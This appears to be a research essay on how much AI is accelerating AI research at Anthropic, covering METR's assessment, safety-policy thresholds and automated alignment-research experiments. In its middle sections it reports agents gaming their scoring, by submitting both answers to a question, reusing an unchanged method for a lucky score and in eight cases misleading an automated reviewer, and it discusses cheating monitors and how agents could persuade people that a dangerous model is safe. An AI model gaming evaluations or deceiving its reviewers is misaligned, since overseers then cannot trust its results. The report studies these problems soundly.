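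| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8x | 2.83x | 1.77x |
| It is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4x | 2.09x | 1.50x |
| It is 1.5 times as wordy and half has little value | 2.7x | 1.63x | 1.31x |

Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The 1.55 figure belongs in the researcher uplift column and corresponds to an overall speed-up of about 1.27.

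The formula also shows why he doubted the 4x survey answer. A true uplift of 4 would mean an overall speed-up of about 2.1, and a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. Yet in the same April 2026 system card, Anthropic put its acceleration "well short of" a doubling. If the formula is roughly right, the staff either overestimated their uplift or were not describing uplift in this sense.

### METR's assessment

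These models estimate research speedup from increased code output. METR instead measured whether Anthropic's AI models were improving faster, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

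METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

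The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. These estimates cover well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

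METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace rose only 1.4 times, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

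Readers can't check the 80%. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge what caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is still much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the data and was free to publish its overall conclusion, but the public has to trust METR's judgment about the cause.

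### Could something else explain the acceleration?

Part of the rise may have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing one big step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

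The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were not good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

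METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI help probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure is about what keeps the pace high now. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high without much help from agents, so a change in training methods can apparently sustain a faster pace for some time. METR's reasons for thinking Anthropic's case is different are among the parts Anthropic redacted.

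### How much uplift a doubling would need

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, researchers must be getting far more help than the code counts suggest. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that models improve both because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If each source contributed half of the old pace, for example, the pace of progress in methods would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra estimates that it would have to increase by a factor of 2 to 3. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

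Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work. She calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

That is several times Kwa's estimate, partly because Kwa used figures from the second quarter and Anthropic had stronger models by October. The formulas also differ. With Greenblatt's exponent, which has no separate step for training compute, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.8 corresponds to an uplift of only about 2.9, very close to Kwa's basic result. The same benchmark data can therefore lead to an uplift estimate of 3 or 10, depending on the formula. The 12x that staff reported is consistent with the higher figure, but it has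 the same weaknesses as the earlier self-reports.

### The threshold of two

The difference between "nearly double" and "double" matters at Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at double. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

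The estimate of 1.97 has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't be distinguished from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

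## Does the speed-up reach safety research?

Anthropic's safety research may not have doubled in speed, even if its work on improving models has. The best reason to expect a large gain is that much of safety research is running experiments, analyzing data and building tools, and Anthropic's Alignment & Safety team was already using Claude Code in August 2025. A program can also score progress on some safety problems, for example by measuring how often a model agrees to a harmful request. An agent can try a fix, check the score and try again, much as a coding agent keeps going until the tests pass.

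In 2026, Anthropic staff and research fellows published two experiments in which agents worked on problems of this kind.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't judge reliably. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which are often wrong. The goal is for the strong model to outperform the weaker one instead of copying its mistakes.

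Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a write-up from April 2026, describe how they gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80% (invented numbers), a student that scores 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Both models were small, with about 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student.

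Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents thought up their own methods, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. After five days, or 800 hours of work across all the agents, their best method had recovered 97%. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

The comparison was uneven. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Unlimited scoring lets agents gradually tune their answers to the test set. Some agents exploited the scoring directly by submitting both possible answers to a question, with everything else unchanged, and learning the right one from the higher score. On a math dataset, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer, which was usually correct. None of the researchers had predicted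 these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries.

Trying the methods on new problems was a better test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, where human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The second-best recovered 75% on math but made coding worse. The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

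Wen and colleagues describe the method in the production test as one of the agents' top ideas, with an original score of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it their most effective. The disappointing result is therefore not direct evidence against the method that scored 0.97, though nobody has shown that method working at production scale either. The researchers suspect they elicited the larger model's preferences too crudely. They also think agents tend to find tricks that depend on the particular models and data they are given.

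### Fixing known failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score.

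The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless a method improved on every one. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly persisted when another AI system tried to provoke the bad behavior over several turns of conversation, which is closer to real use than a fixed list of questions.

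For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human ideas were "one-shot", meaning that the researchers never saw a score and couldn't fix a method that nearly worked. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. One round of feedback might have fixed some of those ideas.

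The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour for the model against $150 an hour for a researcher. We still don't know whether agents have better ideas than people who get the same feedback.

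The team also made an early attempt on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the production test in April, but the audit covered only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit.

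### Can anyone check the work?

Both experiments used problems with a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the most important parts of alignment research have no trustworthy score, so agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. They argue that this could happen even if every agent is trying to help.

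Before a company deploys a new model, someone has to combine all the evidence and estimate how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues call this the overall safety assessment. Researchers can't test the model by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and signs of what is going on inside the model. They then have to judge how well good results on these substitutes predict what the model would do if it had that chance. People are systematically bad at some such judgments. If companies train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will mostly be the ones people don't notice.

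The assessment can also be wrong even when every individual experiment is right. Suppose, for illustration, that three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if the tests are independent, but one time in ten if they share a blind spot. In the second case, anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred. Agents built on the same model are likely to share blind spots.

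Human researchers make these mistakes too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Most sciences recover because later experiments expose the mistakes, but in alignment that might happen only after a company has deployed a dangerous model. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers will miss even more if they lose their own research skills by delegating, as some of Anthropic's engineers feared would happen to their coding skills.

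Chen and colleagues reply that their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. This is a good answer for single results, because a persuasive write-up can't make a failed method count as a success if a hidden benchmark decides the outcome. But someone still has to decide whether those benchmarks measure what matters and whether ten failures are enough, as the August team accepts. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to bother building one, so agents have nothing to optimize against.

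The team also used a monitor to look for cheating, which flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the team warns that its agents were not trying hard to hide.

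The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mostly about whether success on scored problems will ever justify trusting agents on the rest. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems with a clear measure of success. They hope that a good general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents for vaguer problems too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April experiment as an example of early automation, in which people still make most of the important judgments. They also see a leading option in training agents on easy-to-check tasks and hoping the skill carries over to hard ones. But they object that nobody could directly check whether it had carried over, because the original problem is that people can't judge the hard tasks.

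### Can agents choose what to try?

Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work, by running many experiments. The August experiment offers some support for this. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same papers, though, so the result shows only that the agents could pick a starting point from the literature about as well as a human could, not that human ideas are useless.

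In April, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the human baseline when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this small amount of human direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much.

Trying everything works only when a score can identify the best result. Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment on more open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It took 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions, showed various models the work up to each point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's actual step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus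 4.5, which is five months older.

But Anthropic had picked those 129 moments because the researcher was about to go off track. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, and a fraction d of all decisions were bad ones, Claude would win

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

of the time. That is more than half only if d is above 68%. Researchers who go wrong in two decisions out of three should probably let Claude choose. For everyone else, the result is a reason to ask Claude for a second opinion, but they will still have to tell which of its suggestions are better than their own plans.

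Epoch AI found a related weakness in November 2026, when it tried recent models on tasks from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The agents in the two alignment experiments couldn't rely on their first attempts, because they had to try again when they scored low.

If agents are good at improving a score, the scarce skill becomes building a benchmark worth improving on. Wen and colleagues expect this to be the next bottleneck in alignment research. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta and three universities, tested whether an agent could do it. They had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks of research skill and revise them ten times, with different amounts of human help. A good benchmark should be hard for current models, so lower scores are better:

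| Benchmark | Human direction at the start | Muse Spark 1.1's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 90 | 98.0 |
| Judging replies to peer reviewers | One sentence | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Judging replies to peer reviewers | Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

A benchmark can also be hard because it is broken, so the team used a model to reject invalid ones. The model found faults such as tasks that revealed their own answers and a source that the agent had cited but never retrieved. The benchmarks built with detailed human direction were harder and passed more of these checks.

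The evidence is thin. Only one run had no human direction, the model chose a different subject in that run, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. None of the benchmarks measured safety, and Li and colleagues expect the need for human help to change as models improve. Still, the study covers the part of the work that the two alignment experiments left to people, and people with specific ideas made a large difference there.

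### Safety's share of the gain

Researchers who make models more capable use the same agents, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that these researchers' goals are usually easier to measure. They can train a model, test what it can do, adjust the training and repeat. If agents do best where feedback is quick and reliable, capabilities research should gain more than safety research. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, even with excellent agents. Each of their experiments took about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and testing fixes for those would take many long runs.

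On the other hand, Wen and colleagues say alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If safety research depends more on labor and less on compute than capabilities research does, the same gain in researcher productivity will speed up safety research more.

Greenblatt's formula for research output, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55, can be used to estimate how much uplift safety researchers need to keep pace with capabilities research. Suppose that the exponent for safety research is 0.8 and that AI gives capabilities researchers an uplift of 2 (both numbers are invented). Capabilities research then goes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Safety research keeps up if its own researchers have an uplift of at least 1.61, since 1.61^0.8 is also 1.46. It falls behind if their uplift is smaller, which could happen because agents help less with vague problems. Nobody has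 published an exponent or an uplift for safety research, and METR's estimates are for Anthropic's R&D as a whole.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week, July 13–20. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

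Safety teams' share of compute matters more as researchers get faster, because they have more ideas to test. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more compute to match. If safety teams don't get their part of the increase, they will have to wait to test their ideas.

Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough estimate of how moving compute to safety research would affect output. With the same amount of labor, doubling the output of safety research would take about 4.7 times as much compute, raising its share of the total from 6% to 28%. The share for all other work would fall from 94% to 72%, reducing that work's output by about 11%. The formula was not designed for safety research, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that a company could speed up its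 safety research considerably by moving compute, with a fairly small loss of output elsewhere and without waiting for better agents.

It is hard to say exactly what belongs in the 6%, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, may improve both safety and usefulness. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a limit on capabilities compute would give companies a reason to relabel their work. The figure could be below 6% under a strict rule like theirs and well above it under a generous one.

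A small share of compute can still support a lot of research when the experiments are small. The April project, which used models that train in under two hours, cost $18,000, a tiny amount for a leading AI company. Long tests on the strongest models cost far more, and Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to require them.
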